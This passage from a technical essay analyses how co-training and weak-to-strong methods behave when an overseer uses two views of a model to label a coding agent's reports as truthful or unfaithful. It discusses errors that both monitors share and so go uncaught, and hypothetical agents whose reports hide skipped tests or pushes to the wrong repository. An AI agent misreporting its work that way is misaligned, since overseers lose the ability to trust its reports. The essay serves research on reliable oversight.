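| 10 | 100% | 25.9% | 79.5% | 87.1% |
| 12 | 100% | 69.8% | 58.9% | 65.1% |
| 14 | 100% | 99.2% | 50.2% | 50.4% |

For six rounds, purity falls by only about half a percentage point a round, so an overseer checking a sample of the new labels would have little reason to worry. During these rounds, the wrong labels grow at least as fast as the right ones, but from a much smaller base. Once the unfaithful reports are nearly all covered, few correct labels remain to be added, while the wrong ones keep nearly doubling. By round 14, the procedure calls almost every report unfaithful. Balcan and colleagues calculated that with equal classes, accuracy peaks when coverage and opposite coverage add up to 100%, which happens here just after round 8.

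Cutting the noise to a tenth delays the collapse by only a little over three rounds, because opposite coverage roughly doubles each round. With the same starting point and η = 0.1, accuracy peaks at 72% in round 7. With η = 0.001, it reaches 99% in round 9 but falls to 81% by round 14.

Balcan and colleagues checked their analysis on artificial data with 10,000 clusters in each view, 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative. Each cluster again had three links to the other view, but now each link had a fixed chance of leading to the wrong class. At noise rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, coverage of the positive clusters grew exponentially, and so did errors on the negative clusters after a delay. Overall accuracy began to fall at roughly the predicted point. Labels spread evenly in these simulations because the graphs were random. In real data, wrong labels might stay within one group of reports or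 reach a large group all at once.

A noisy example in this model pairs a description typical of one class with a description typical of the other, so two well-trained classifiers should disagree about it, and the agreement filter can discard it. The wrong-repository case is a shared error. Its wording and its log both look like those of a truthful report, so there is no mismatch and it adds nothing to η. If η is zero, the equations predict that accuracy will climb to 100%, even though every report of this kind keeps the label "truthful". Stopping early helps against noise that builds up over the rounds, but it doesn't correct an error that was present from the start.

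### When a student corrects its pseudo-labels

A serious objection to these calculations is that they assume a model trained on wrong labels will reproduce them, and often it doesn't. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models were usually more accurate than their teachers. The co-trained models in *Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* were likewise often more accurate than their pseudo-labels.

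Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, worked out conditions under which this must happen. In their setting, a teacher labels some examples and abstains on the rest, and a student trains on the labels. They distinguish pseudo-label correction, where the student makes fewer mistakes than the teacher on the examples the teacher labelled, from coverage expansion, where the student does well on the examples where the teacher abstained. An agreement filter fits this setting, with the pair of views as the teacher. In the blind-spot example, it labels 18,105 reports and abstains on 1,895.

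The argument relies on neighbours, which are examples that differ only slightly, such as paraphrases of the same text. Suppose an unfaithful report is wrongly labelled "truthful", but most of its paraphrases are labelled correctly. If a student copies the mistake only for that report, it isn't robust, meaning that small changes in wording change its answer. If it calls all the paraphrases truthful too, it contradicts many of its training labels. A student that is robust and fits most of its training labels therefore has to correct the wrong one.

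To turn this into a bound, Lang and colleagues use their own version of expansion, with a strength c between 0 and 1. (This c has nothing to do with coverage in the equations above.) Within one true class, take any large enough group of correctly labelled examples on which some possible student is right and robust. The share of wrongly labelled examples that have a neighbour in the group must be more than c times the share of correctly labelled examples that the group contains. If α is the share of wrong pseudo-labels in the class, which must be below one half, and the student is fully robust, then

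student's error ≤ student's disagreement with the pseudo-labels + α(1 − 1.5c)

Suppose 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong and the student disagrees with 8% of them. If c were 0, the bound on the student's error would be 18%, the sum of the two rates. With a c of 0.8, the bound is 6%, which is lower than the teacher's 10% error. If the student isn't robust on every example, the bound in this example rises by a quarter of the share of examples on which robustness fails.

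Coverage expansion needs more structure. The unlabelled examples must have neighbours among both the correctly and the wrongly labelled ones, in roughly the right proportions. In the ideal case, where c is 1 and the student is fully robust,

error on unlabelled examples ≤ (disagreement with the pseudo-labels − α) / (1 − 2α)

A perfect student would disagree with exactly the 10% of labels that are wrong, so the bound on its error is zero. A student that disagrees with 14% has an error of at most 5%. Blum and Mitchell's 1998 assumptions are an example of this ideal case, and the theorem reproduces their result.

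In *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (2020), Wei, Shen and colleagues had already used expansion to explain self-training. According to Lang and colleagues, that theory requires students whose answers hardly ever change anywhere in a neighbourhood, and its adapted form applies only if the teacher labels at least two thirds of the examples. Lang and colleagues' own theorems have no minimum for the share of labelled examples, and they have a version for students that give most examples the same label as most of their neighbours.

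They tested the theory on film reviews from the IMDb website. The teacher was a crude rule that called a review positive if it contained "incredible" more often than "horrible", negative in the opposite case, and otherwise abstained. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained text representation, and a paraphrasing model generated the neighbours. They trained the student five times and reported the worst result:

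| True class | Wrong pseudo-labels | Measured c | Bound on student's error | Student's worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 11% | 0.85 | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 33% | 0.50 | 37% | 35% |

The bounds come from a tighter version of the theorem. The student corrected most of the wrong labels on negative reviews. On positive reviews, where a third of the labels were wrong and expansion was weaker, it did slightly worse than the rule. The theory predicted both outcomes. On reviews the rule hadn't labelled, the student's worst error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing.

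The choice of student also affects whether errors in the pseudo-labels get corrected. A classifier that counts words could fit every pseudo-label by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", and so correct none of the errors.

This measurement comes from one data set with a very simple teacher. Lang and colleagues also used a heuristic to search for the group with the weakest expansion, so the true value of c may be lower than they measured. A bigger obstacle for an overseer is that measuring c requires knowing which pseudo-labels are wrong. With 200 trusted labels and a blind spot of 5%, only about ten of the known errors would come from the blind spot.

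### Why a coherent block of errors survives

Correction depends on wrong labels having correctly labelled neighbours, as scattered errors usually do. In a blind spot, if both views mislabel a report, they will probably mislabel a paraphrase of it too. The student can then repeat the error while fitting the training labels perfectly and giving every neighbour the same answer, so neither the need to fit the labels nor the need for consistency between neighbours pushes it towards a correction.

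Little of the guarantee is left in the earlier example. Suppose the 1,000 reports in the blind spot are all unfaithful and the other errors are equally common in both classes. Then about 15% of the agreed labels on unfaithful reports are wrong, with about 1,000 of these errors in the blind spot and only 18 elsewhere. Even if all 18 have correctly labelled neighbours, c can't exceed 2%, because the errors in the blind spot have none. With c this small, the theorem can guarantee at most that the student's error falls by about 3%. If the same number of errors were scattered among correct labels, c could be high and the student might remove most of them, but the precision formula would give the same result.

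Burns and colleagues tested how the kind of error in a teacher's labels affects the student. They took a representation of science questions from a model in the GPT-4 family and trained weak teachers that could use only some of its features. The students could use all the features, so they could imitate the teachers' mistakes exactly, and they hardly improved on their teachers. The researchers then made labels as accurate as the teachers' by flipping correct labels at random. Students trained on these became much more accurate than their labels. In a third test, the researchers added random flips to the labels of a teacher that used 300 features. The students ended up about as accurate as that teacher, having removed the random errors but kept the teacher's own.

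In another experiment, Burns and colleagues made the weak model trivial to imitate by adding a sentence to each prompt that stated its answer. They measured how much of the performance gap between the weak model and a student trained on true labels was closed by a student trained on the weak model's labels. Adding the sentence reduced this share from around 20% to 0.2%. With their training method that encourages a student to favor its own confident predictions over its labels, the share fell from around 80% to about 5%. The added sentence is artificial, but when a model is trained on pseudo-labels from its own views, the mistakes in those labels may be nearly as easy for it to predict.

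Other tasks give similar results. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025), small models learned to add longer and longer numbers by training on their own answers. Training on these answers did more harm than training on similarly accurate answers with random errors. In *Pseudo2Real* (2025), a speech recognition teacher transcribed "said" as "side" in accented speech, and the student then made the same mistake.

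Theory published since 2023 explains the difference in several ways. The simplest comes from *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026), which analyses a linear student with d features and n labels. The student's error has two parts:

error = systematic part + τ²·d / (n − d − 1)

Here τ² is the variance of the teacher's random noise. With 100 features, going from 2,000 labels to 20,000 cuts the random part to about a tenth. The systematic part comes from a consistent bias in the teacher and doesn't depend on n, so adding pseudo-labels doesn't correct a shared error.

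Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, relate the student's improvement to how badly it fits its labels. With all three quantities measured as mean squared differences,

student's error ≤ teacher's error − student's misfit with the teacher's labels

If the teacher's error is 0.10 and the misfit is 0.04, the student's error is at most 0.06. The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem, with the student as the closest point to the teacher's labels in the set of functions it could learn. That set must be convex (any weighted average of two functions in it is also in it) and must contain the truth. If the truth lies outside the set, the bound is weaker. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. In a blind spot where the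 student fits wrong labels perfectly, the misfit is zero, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement.

For linear students, *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) divides a teacher's error into a part the student can represent and a part it can't. In the basic case, the student inherits all of the first part and filters out the second. The paper constructs two situations in which the teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. A student that shares the views' representation is in the worse position, because it can represent whatever mistakes the views make. Missing information is a separate limit. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (2026) studies a model in which the student can suppress the teacher's random variation but can't recover a part of the truth that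 the teacher couldn't represent.

Stopping training early sometimes helps, because a student may learn the general pattern before it learns the teacher's mistakes. Burns and colleagues saw accuracy rise and then fall within a single pass through the data when the student was much stronger than the teacher. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) proves that early stopping can correct the teacher's errors when pseudo-labels are abundant. But how early training must stop depends on how easy the errors are to learn. When Burns and colleagues put all the wrong labels on the longest prompts, students learned those errors much faster than an ordinary weak model's errors. A blind spot with a recognisable pattern is probably more like the long-prompt errors, so students would learn it quickly too.

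### What could still correct a blind spot

Whether a block of errors is coherent depends on the student. A stronger student might detect that the branch in the log differs from the one in the user's request, and its representation could place the blind-spot reports close to other failed deliveries that are correctly labelled. Some of the reports' neighbours would then lie outside the block, and correction could start.

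Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, divide the clues in the data into easy ones, which both teacher and student can use, and hard ones, which only the student can use. The student can learn the hard clues from examples that contain both kinds. For instance, an agent might skip a test and also push to the wrong repository. If the views, acting as the teacher, detect the skipped test and correctly label the agent's report unfaithful, the student can learn from that label that a wrong repository is a bad sign. It can then apply this to reports where the repository is the only thing wrong.

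They tested the idea with a small language model as teacher and a larger one as student, and varied the share of examples that appeared to contain both kinds of clue. The student's accuracy generally rose with that share. With too few such examples, it could do worse than its teacher.

In their simulations, however, the teacher guesses at random when it sees only a hard clue, so its wrong labels partly cancel out. In a blind spot, the wrong labels are all the same. Suppose 100 reports with a wrong repository also have a skipped test, and 1,000 don't. The student's training data then pairs the hard clue with the label "unfaithful" 100 times and "truthful" 1,000 times, so the student is more likely to learn that a wrong repository is harmless. Lang and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that fewer than half the labels in a class are wrong, and an overseer would want the same to hold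 within each kind of report.

Differences between teacher and student make correction more likely. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained students on labels from weaker models, using 12 model pairs and 15 language tasks. The students gained less on tasks where their initial mistakes resembled the teacher's (a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain). Controlling for the accuracy gap between teacher and student weakened the correlation to −0.35, but it was still clear. These are correlations across tasks, so they don't prove that making a pair less similar would increase the gain.

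Using pseudo-labels as rewards can also limit the damage from incorrect labels. In *Pseudo-Labels as Rewards, Not Targets* (2026), a speech-recognition student produces several transcripts and receives a higher reward for those closer to the teacher's. A mistake by the teacher has almost no effect unless the student sometimes makes the same mistake, because otherwise all the student's transcripts lose the same amount of reward and their ranking doesn't change. The method depends on two different models rarely making the same errors, but two views of one model may well share errors, which the reward would then strengthen.

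An overseer cannot tell from unlabelled data alone, however much there is, whether any of this has worked. Li and Cai prove that disagreements between teachers show how their errors differ, but not what error they have in common. They give an example of two possible worlds in which an overseer with unlimited unlabelled data would see the same thing, though a student trained on the first teacher's labels does better than that teacher in one world and worse in the other. Without trusted labels, any method for telling the worlds apart will be wrong at least half the time in one of them. A few trusted labels can be enough to choose how to weight two teachers, but the weights have to add up to one, so every weighted average still contains the full error that both teachers share.

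## Choosing two views of a model

Neither the agreement filter nor retraining reliably removes errors that both views share, so an overseer has to choose views that rarely share errors. The overseer can, for example, read the model's activations in different places, ask it the same question in different ways, or give two copies of it different evidence. In a good pair, each view is enough to predict the label by itself, and the two views depend on each other as little as possible.

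### How two views come to fail together

Unfaithful reports come in different kinds, such as those that hide a skipped test, an unopened file or a branch pushed to the wrong repository. Two classifiers can make independent mistakes within each kind and still share many errors overall. Among the unfaithful reports,

Pr(both wrong) = sum over kinds of (the kind's share) × (view A's error rate on it) × (view B's error rate on it)

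Suppose 1,000 of the 7,400 unfaithful reports are of a kind that each classifier mislabels 90% of the time, and each mislabels 5% of the rest. Each classifier then mislabels 1,220 reports. If their errors are independent within each group, both are wrong on about 826 reports, compared with only about 201 if their errors were independent across all 7,400. If a different 1,000 reports were hard for each classifier, each would still mislabel 1,220, but they would share only about 104 errors.

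The kind of report affects both the wording and the log, so the two views remain correlated even once the label is known. An overseer can't avoid such common causes entirely, because both views describe the same work, but can look for views that fail on different kinds of report.

### Two readouts of one forward pass

A forward pass is one run of a language model over a text, in which the model computes each layer's activations from those of the layer before. An overseer could get two views from one pass by using probes at two layers, probes on non-overlapping parts of one layer, or a probe and the output probabilities (the chances the model gives to each possible next word, such as "truthful" or "unfaithful").

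Pairs of activations from two layers of one pass take little compute to collect, but they are a hard case for co-training because the earlier activations determine the later ones. In Blum and Mitchell's graph, each early description is then connected only to the later description it produces. A label can spread among early descriptions that lead to the same later one, but never from one later description to another, so the graph has as many components as there are distinct later descriptions, compared with two under conditional independence. Two layers of one pass therefore come close to what Blum and Mitchell call an "unhelpful" distribution, in which the two views are always identical and labels from one may give no useful information about the other.

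The problem is somewhat less severe in practice. Probes generalise to similar activations, so probes on two layers can differ even when one layer's activations determine the other's. A probe also usually reads the activations at a single position in the text, while later layers at that position contain information from other positions. Balcan and colleagues' example of two nearly identical lists shows that small differences between views can be enough for co-training to work, as long as the classifiers are never confident and wrong.

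Choosing layers that are far apart may reduce accuracy. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Bürger and colleagues found that the middle layers of small models such as Llama-3-8B best predicted whether a statement was true. In later layers, the information was either lost or no longer linearly separable. A middle and a late layer would therefore give one good view and a worse one derived from it, while two neighbouring middle layers would give nearly the same view.

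Disjoint parts of a layer would work better if each part described something different. Chen, Weinberger and Chen (2011), in *Automatic Feature Decomposition for Single View Co-training*, built a data set that divided this way. Each of its 6,000 images showed two handwritten digits. In one class, the left digit was a 1 or 2 and the right a 5 or 6. In the other, the left was a 3 or 4 and the right a 7 or 8. With one labelled image per class, training on those two images alone gave an average error of 18.64%, and co-training on randomly divided pixels gave 13.78%.

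Their own method reduced the error to 3.99%. It learns the division during training, allows only one classifier to use each pixel, and requires the expansion inequality to hold on average over the unlabelled data. The good division here was between the left digit and the right digit. Nobody knows of a similar boundary inside a layer of a language model, and different parts of the layer may well carry the same information.

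### What dividing one description costs

In *Analyzing the Effectiveness and Applicability of Co-training*, Nigam and Ghani (2000) found that, on text, algorithms that used a natural, independent split of the features did better than those that ignored it. When there was no natural split, an artificial one could still help.

*Weakly Supervised Natural Language Learning Without Redundant Views* (Ng and Cardie, 2003) reported a less encouraging result. Ng and Cardie's program had to identify which noun phrases in a text refer to the same thing. It described each pair of phrases by 25 features, such as whether they agree in gender. Ng and Cardie tried three ways of dividing these features into two views, which were at random, by a heuristic, and by type. They evaluated the program by F-measure, which combines precision (the share of the program's links that are correct) with recall (the share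 of true links that it finds).

| Best F-measure | First data set | Second data set |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled text only | 55.5 | 43.8 |
| Co-training | 60.1 | 53.3 |
| Self-training | 64.1 | 58.3 |

Co-training had the higher precision on both data sets but much lower recall. Ng and Cardie took this as a sign that neither view was sufficient, because the split prevented the classifiers from combining features across views. Their self-training method also filtered labels by agreement, training several classifiers on different random samples of the labelled data and accepting a new label only if they all agreed.

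In *When Does Co-Training Work in Real Data?*, Du, Ling and Zhou (2010) measured both conditions on 30 data sets. They measured sufficiency by how far the accuracy of each view, and of the two together, fell short of 100%. They measured dependence by whether, within each class, one view could predict a feature of the other better than guessing that feature's most common value. With random splits, co-training did better than training on the labelled data alone on 5 data sets and worse on 8. When they used all the labels to search for splits that scored well on both measures, it did better on 13 and worse on one.

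An overseer doesn't have all the labels. The same kind of search gave 8 wins and 5 losses when it used only the small training sets, and Du and colleagues concluded that both the checks and the splits were unreliable in that case.

Their results also show that a random split is safe when each feature alone predicts the label fairly well. Co-training won with all 20 random splits of a medical data set where every feature alone was more than 79% accurate, but lost with all 20 on a chess data set where most features alone were only about 55% accurate. Removing information from a view makes it less dependent on the other view, but if the label depends on a combination of facts, the split may leave neither view with enough information to determine it. Truthfulness is such a label, because judging it means comparing what a report claims with what the agent did.

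### A probe and a written verdict

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compared probes with models' own judgements on the same items. A probe can be accurate enough to serve as a view, at least for some labels. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), simple probes recognised high-stakes conversations about as well as medium-sized language models that had been prompted or fine-tuned for the task. Their mean AUROC was above 0.91. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

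*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) trained probes on expert ratings of summaries. Such a probe has an advantage over the judge's own score because it can learn the experts' rating scale, so the study also used the same 1,280 rated summaries to fit methods based only on the judge's output. On 320 other summaries, the probe agreed with the experts better than the best output-based method in seven of eight combinations of judge and criterion. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (2026) found more mixed results for judging whether documents were relevant to search queries. Probes and written judgements gave different signals, and neither was always better.

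In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) give a reason to expect the two views to share mistakes. They had Google's Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions, then showed it each answer and asked whether the answer was correct. The model endorsed 98% of its correct answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. A probe on the activations just after the answer, before they asked for a verdict, predicted that verdict with an AUROC of 0.986.

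The researchers trained this probe to predict the verdict, so a probe trained to predict correctness might make different mistakes. But its input would still be activations that already largely determine the verdict. The activations also contained some information that the model's outputs lacked. When the model replaced a wrong answer, the activations weakly predicted whether the new answer would be right (an AUROC of 0.614), while the outputs did not predict this at all.

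Bias in the judge may also affect both views. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) used activations from four judge models, taken before the verdict, to predict whether each judge would change its verdict if the two answers it was comparing were swapped. A probe that reads these activations could therefore pick up the bias, though the result doesn't prove that the activations cause it.

A probe can also accurately detect something other than the label. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models arithmetic problems with errors inserted into the earlier steps. Probes detected the altered steps with an AUROC above 0.98, but were near chance at predicting whether the inserted error would make the final answer wrong. The models' stated confidence didn't help predict this either, because it fell into two extreme groups with similar error rates. A probe that detects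 a failed test in an agent's log could have the same weakness, since the agent can report a failed test honestly or dishonestly.

### Asking the model twice

With two separate runs, the activations in one run no longer determine those in the other. How much this helps depends on how the runs differ.

Changing only the random seed used to sample the model's answer helps least. The two answers are independent draws for any one report, but across reports they aren't independent given the label, because both runs are likely to fail on the same difficult reports. If the model is wrong 90% of the time on a tenth of the reports and 1% of the time on the others, the correlation between the two runs' errors is about 0.8. Disagreement between seeds can show where the model is unsure, but the second run adds no new information about the report.

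Rephrasing the question can expose mistakes that depend on its wording. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) concludes that models' representations of truth rely on superficial resemblance, so such mistakes may be common. But the model reads the same log both times, so if it misunderstood what a command did, rephrasing the question may not correct the misunderstanding.

An overseer could also ask in one run whether the report is truthful and in the other whether it is misleading. A model that tends to say yes will sometimes say yes to both, and the contradiction reveals its bias. This could be useful because Gemma said yes to most of its own wrong answers. It wouldn't help if the model was consistently mistaken about the report.

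The two views that differ most are a direct answer and an answer after written reasoning. While reasoning, the model can compare each claim with the log and may find a skipped test that it missed when answering directly. The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, which didn't use written reasoning, suggests that even a simple second look can draw on different information. Among wrong answers, the probability the model had originally given to an answer didn't help predict whether it would later reject that answer (an AUROC of 0.481), but its stated confidence did (0.737). The model can still reach the same wrong verdict if its reasoning starts from a false belief, for example that any successful push delivers the work.

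### Splitting the evidence

The overseer can go further by showing one copy of the judge only the report and the other only the action log. Neither copy can then be misled by what only the other sees, such as reassuring wording in the report or a confusing log.

But the log reader has no access to what the agent claimed. In the file-review experiment by Smyth and colleagues, a log reader that flagged every run with a skipped file would have been wrong about a fifth of them, because the final response in those runs wasn't misleading. The report reader has even less evidence.

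One remedy is to give the log reader the user's request and a list of the report's claims, such as "all tests pass" and "the branch is pushed". A separate program can extract the list and leave out the report's tone, hedges and explanations. The overseer should also remove the agent's own commentary from the log, since it may repeat the report almost word for word. The log reader can then check the claims, and only the report reader sees how the agent worded them. Sharing the claims reintroduces some dependence between the views, because a report's claims and its wording are related, but the log view can't determine the label without them.

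### Views from separately trained models

An overseer could also take one view from a different model. Researchers have tested this directly, though it is no longer co-training on two views of one model.

*Co-training Improves Prompt-based Learning for Large Language Models* (Lang et al., 2022) reports the closest experiment, which paired a large prompted model with DeBERTa, a much smaller language model. The models are now old, but the design is close to what an overseer would need. Hunter Lang also led the 2024 theoretical work on weak-to-strong generalization.

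In the first setting, the researchers could see only the output probabilities of OpenAI's GPT-3. They put each of four labelled examples into its own prompt and ran every unlabelled text through all four prompts. The first view was the probabilities GPT-3 gave to the label words and other likely words. A small model learned to correct and combine the four sets of probabilities. The other words helped because GPT-3 often output "Date" when the closest available label was "Number", and the small model could learn that connection. The second view was DeBERTa's internal representation of the same text, with a classifier on top.

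In the second setting, the researchers had full access to the model T0 and used no labelled examples. The first view was T0's initial numerical encoding of the words. They kept T0 fixed and trained only a "soft prompt", a set of 20 vectors placed before the text. The second view was again DeBERTa's representation.

In both settings, each model labelled the unlabelled data, and the other model trained on the half with the most reliable labels. This share rose by ten percentage points a round over five rounds, and the models relabelled the data each time. The researchers judged reliability by either the model's confidence or whether an example's nearest neighbours had the same label. They tested the method on deciding whether one text implies another (RTE and CB), identifying what type of answer a question calls for (TREC), and answering yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ).

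| Accuracy | RTE | CB | TREC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 view before co-training | 62.8% | 76.8% | 77.2% | – |
| GPT-3 view after | 64.9% | 83.5% | 78.3% | – |
| DeBERTa after co-training with GPT-3 | 67.4% | 86.2% | 80.6% | – |
| T0 before co-training | 68.9% | 58.9% | – | 56.4% |
| T0 after | 87.0% | 67.9% | – | 49.1% |
| DeBERTa after co-training with T0 | 86.3% | 67.9% | – | 48.9% |
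| DeBERTa trained on all the true labels | 93.3% | 95.2% | 96.7% | 86.1% |

The best result was on RTE with T0, where co-training raised accuracy by 18 points without any labelled examples. The neighbour check helped, because 90% of the first labels it selected from T0 were correct. With GPT-3 on the same task, the gain was small because the output view wasn't sufficient. Even when trained on all the true labels, a model combining GPT-3's probabilities reached only 67.8% accuracy. The exchange between views also added little there, since DeBERTa reached 67.2% without it, by training on labels from a standard method for combining the four prompts. On CB and TREC, however, DeBERTa did clearly better with co-training than with that method.

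The failures had different causes. On BoolQ, the initial labels were too poor. After the first round, the error rates for the two classes added up to 93%, and by the next round their sum had reached 98%. Blum and Mitchell's theorem no longer applies when the sum reaches 100%.

On CB with T0, DeBERTa selected labels that were 98% correct, but the soft prompt had 40,960 trainable parameters and only 112 training examples, so it overfitted. Its own labels got worse, and the two models ended up making almost identical predictions. An overseer who saw only the rising agreement could have mistaken this for success. The researchers also used 500 labelled TREC examples to choose the training settings, so the method needed more labels than the four in the prompts.

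For images, *Meta Co-Training* (Rothenberger and Diochnos, 2023) took its views from five separately pretrained vision models. It used ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with labels for 10% of the training images. To test sufficiency, it trained a small classifier on each view. The classifiers trained on the DINOv2 and CLIP views reached accuracies of 82.7% and 80.9%, but the other three ranged from 32.6% to 75.8%.

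Rothenberger and Diochnos tested independence by training a network to predict one model's view of an image from another's, then trying to recognise the category from the prediction. Accuracy never exceeded 0.156%, hardly better than the 0.1% expected from guessing. They considered this compelling evidence of independence, though not proof.

A more likely explanation for the near-chance accuracy is that the prediction network failed to learn. A classifier can identify the category of about 80% of the images from CLIP's view alone, so even if CLIP's and DINOv2's views had only the category in common, a good prediction of one from the other would usually reveal it. Du and colleagues avoid this problem by testing within one category at a time.

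Combining the DINOv2 and CLIP views gave 85.1% accuracy, better than either alone. The pseudo-labels don't explain the gain, since accuracy on ImageNet fell over the rounds of ordinary co-training. Rothenberger and Diochnos attribute the fall to a difference in how much information the two views contain. Their method adjusts each classifier according to whether its pseudo-labels help the other do better on trusted labels, and it reached 85.2% on this pair. But it still did worse than DINOv2 alone when the other view was weak, reaching 81.2% with a view that gave only 48.5% by itself.

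### Causes that no split removes

Using separate models doesn't remove every common cause of error. Developers train their models on much of the same public text, including its misconceptions, and often on human judgements that contain similar mistakes. If many programmers assume a successful push means the work is delivered, two models can both learn this assumption and apply it to different evidence from the same session.

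*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found a strong overlap in errors between language models and Jev, a cheaper alternative to a language-model judge. On 84 of Jev's most confident wrong answers, language models repeated Jev's answer in 96.0% of their verdicts, against 50.3% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's. Some of these may not be clear errors, because the human raters disagreed about many of the items. On a health benchmark, with another decision model, the overlap was smaller (44.4% against an expected 24.8%). The result for confident errors is particularly relevant to co-training, which usually passes on the labels a classifier is most confident about.

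Trusted labels can have the same problem. If the people who checked the 200 reports also assumed that a successful push delivered the work, both views would learn that mistake from the trusted labels, and comparing the views with those labels wouldn't expose it.

### A ranking for the coding-agent reports

No published experiment has compared all these pairs on one task, so this ranking relies on related evidence and how the views are built.

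1. **The report's wording, and the log with the request and a bare list of claims.** Each copy of the judge has evidence that the other lacks, and the log reader can check what the agent claimed. The report reader will be weaker, so it should label only reports with telling phrases and abstain on the rest. Under Blum and Mitchell's theorem, a weak predictor in one view can be enough to start training the other, though the theorem assumes conditional independence. If a second, separately trained model is available, it should read one of the two views.

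2. **A probe from one run, and a verdict after written reasoning from another.** Both runs use the report and the whole log, so each view has a better chance of being sufficient. The two views are also more likely to share a misunderstanding of the log. This is the best choice if the report's wording turns out to predict almost nothing.

3. **Rephrased or negated questions.** These are cheap and can reveal mistakes caused by wording or a tendency to say yes. They are more useful as an extra check on either of the pairs above than as the main views.

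4. **A probe and the output probabilities from the same run.** The probe may contain information that the output lacks, but the model computes both from the same reading of the log.

5. **Two layers, two parts of one layer, or two random seeds.** These views have the least new information to offer each other, so training on them would be close to self-training.

With any of these pairs, the judge should not be the agent that wrote the report. In the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma was better at rejecting plausible wrong answers that it hadn't written than at rejecting its own.

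## Measuring how far the views' errors coincide

The ranking of view pairs is based on evidence from other tasks, so an overseer should test any chosen pair on the reports that pair will label. The test needs trusted labels, because only they show when a view is wrong.

### Counting shared errors

The procedure has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of the reports that the views will label.
2. Have people check each one without seeing either view's label, which might sway them.
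3. Label the same reports with both views. Neither view may have trained on these trusted labels, since a classifier makes fewer mistakes on examples it has learned from.
4. Sort the reports into a two-by-two table, according to whether each view is right or wrong.

If the same 200 trusted labels are also needed to train the views, the overseer can train on 160 of them, test on the other 40, and rotate until every report has been in the test set once.

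Suppose that each view is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation between their errors is 0.5. The expected table for 200 reports is:

| | View B right | View B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| View A right | 171 | 9 |
| View A wrong | 9 | 11 |

Four numbers summarise it:

- The both-wrong share is 11/200, or 5.5%. These are the errors that an agreement filter can't catch.
- Exactly one view is right on 18/200, or 9%. On these reports, one view has something to teach the other.
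- The error correlation, by the earlier formula, is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.5. When the views' error rates differ, e₁·e₂ replaces e² and √(e₁(1 − e₁)·e₂(1 − e₂)) replaces e(1 − e).
- Cohen's kappa compares how often the views are right or wrong together with how often independent views would be. It is (observed − expected)/(1 − expected). The observed share is 91% and the expected share is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, so kappa is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5.

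Kappa and the correlation are equal whenever the two error rates are equal. For that case, *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets kappa as the probability that one classifier copies the other's result, assuming it otherwise succeeds or fails independently at the same rate. An overseer would therefore see a kappa of 0.5 if view B copied view A's result half the time.

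### How little 200 labels settle

A table like this one is strong evidence that the views are dependent. If they were independent and had the same error rates, they would both be wrong on about 2 of the 200 reports, and the chance that they would both be wrong on 11 or more is well under one in 10,000.

The size of the dependence is much less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the both-wrong share is about 3.1% to 9.6%, or roughly 620 to 1,920 shared errors among the 20,000 reports. For the correlation, the interval is about 0.3 to 0.7. Quadrupling the labels to 800 would halve the width of that interval, to about 0.4 to 0.6.

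Finding few shared errors doesn't prove independence either. If both views were wrong on only 2 of the 200 reports, the true share could still be as high as 3.6%. With error rates of 10%, that would mean a correlation of nearly 0.3 between the views' errors.

The problem gets worse when the overseer separates faithful and unfaithful reports, as the precision formula requires. Only about 74 of the 200 reports would be unfaithful, and with the same error rates, both views would miss about 4 of them. The interval for the share of unfaithful reports that both views miss would be about 2% to 13%.

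Klein and colleagues recommend finding such intervals by bootstrapping, which is simple. The overseer draws 200 reports from the sample at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates kappa. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the kappa values form the interval. In their simulations, the interval was still about 0.2 wide at 400 trials. They advise collecting at least 1,000 trials and aiming for about 75% accuracy, and no more than 90%, because very accurate classifiers make too few errors to compare. In small samples from very accurate classifiers, the kappa estimate also tends to be too low, which would make two views look more independent than they are.

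An overseer can't follow the advice about accuracy by picking harder reports, because the table has to describe the reports that the views will label. The advice about sample size matters most for choosing between pairs of views. When Klein and colleagues reanalysed a comparison of 52 vision models with people, every model's interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking. Similarly, an overseer with 200 labels has little reason to prefer a pair with a kappa of 0.4 to one with 0.5.

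The reports in the both-wrong cell are also worth rechecking by hand. If a trusted label is wrong and both views are right, the report appears in this cell as a shared error. With only 11 reports in the cell, two or three such mistakes would noticeably change the result.

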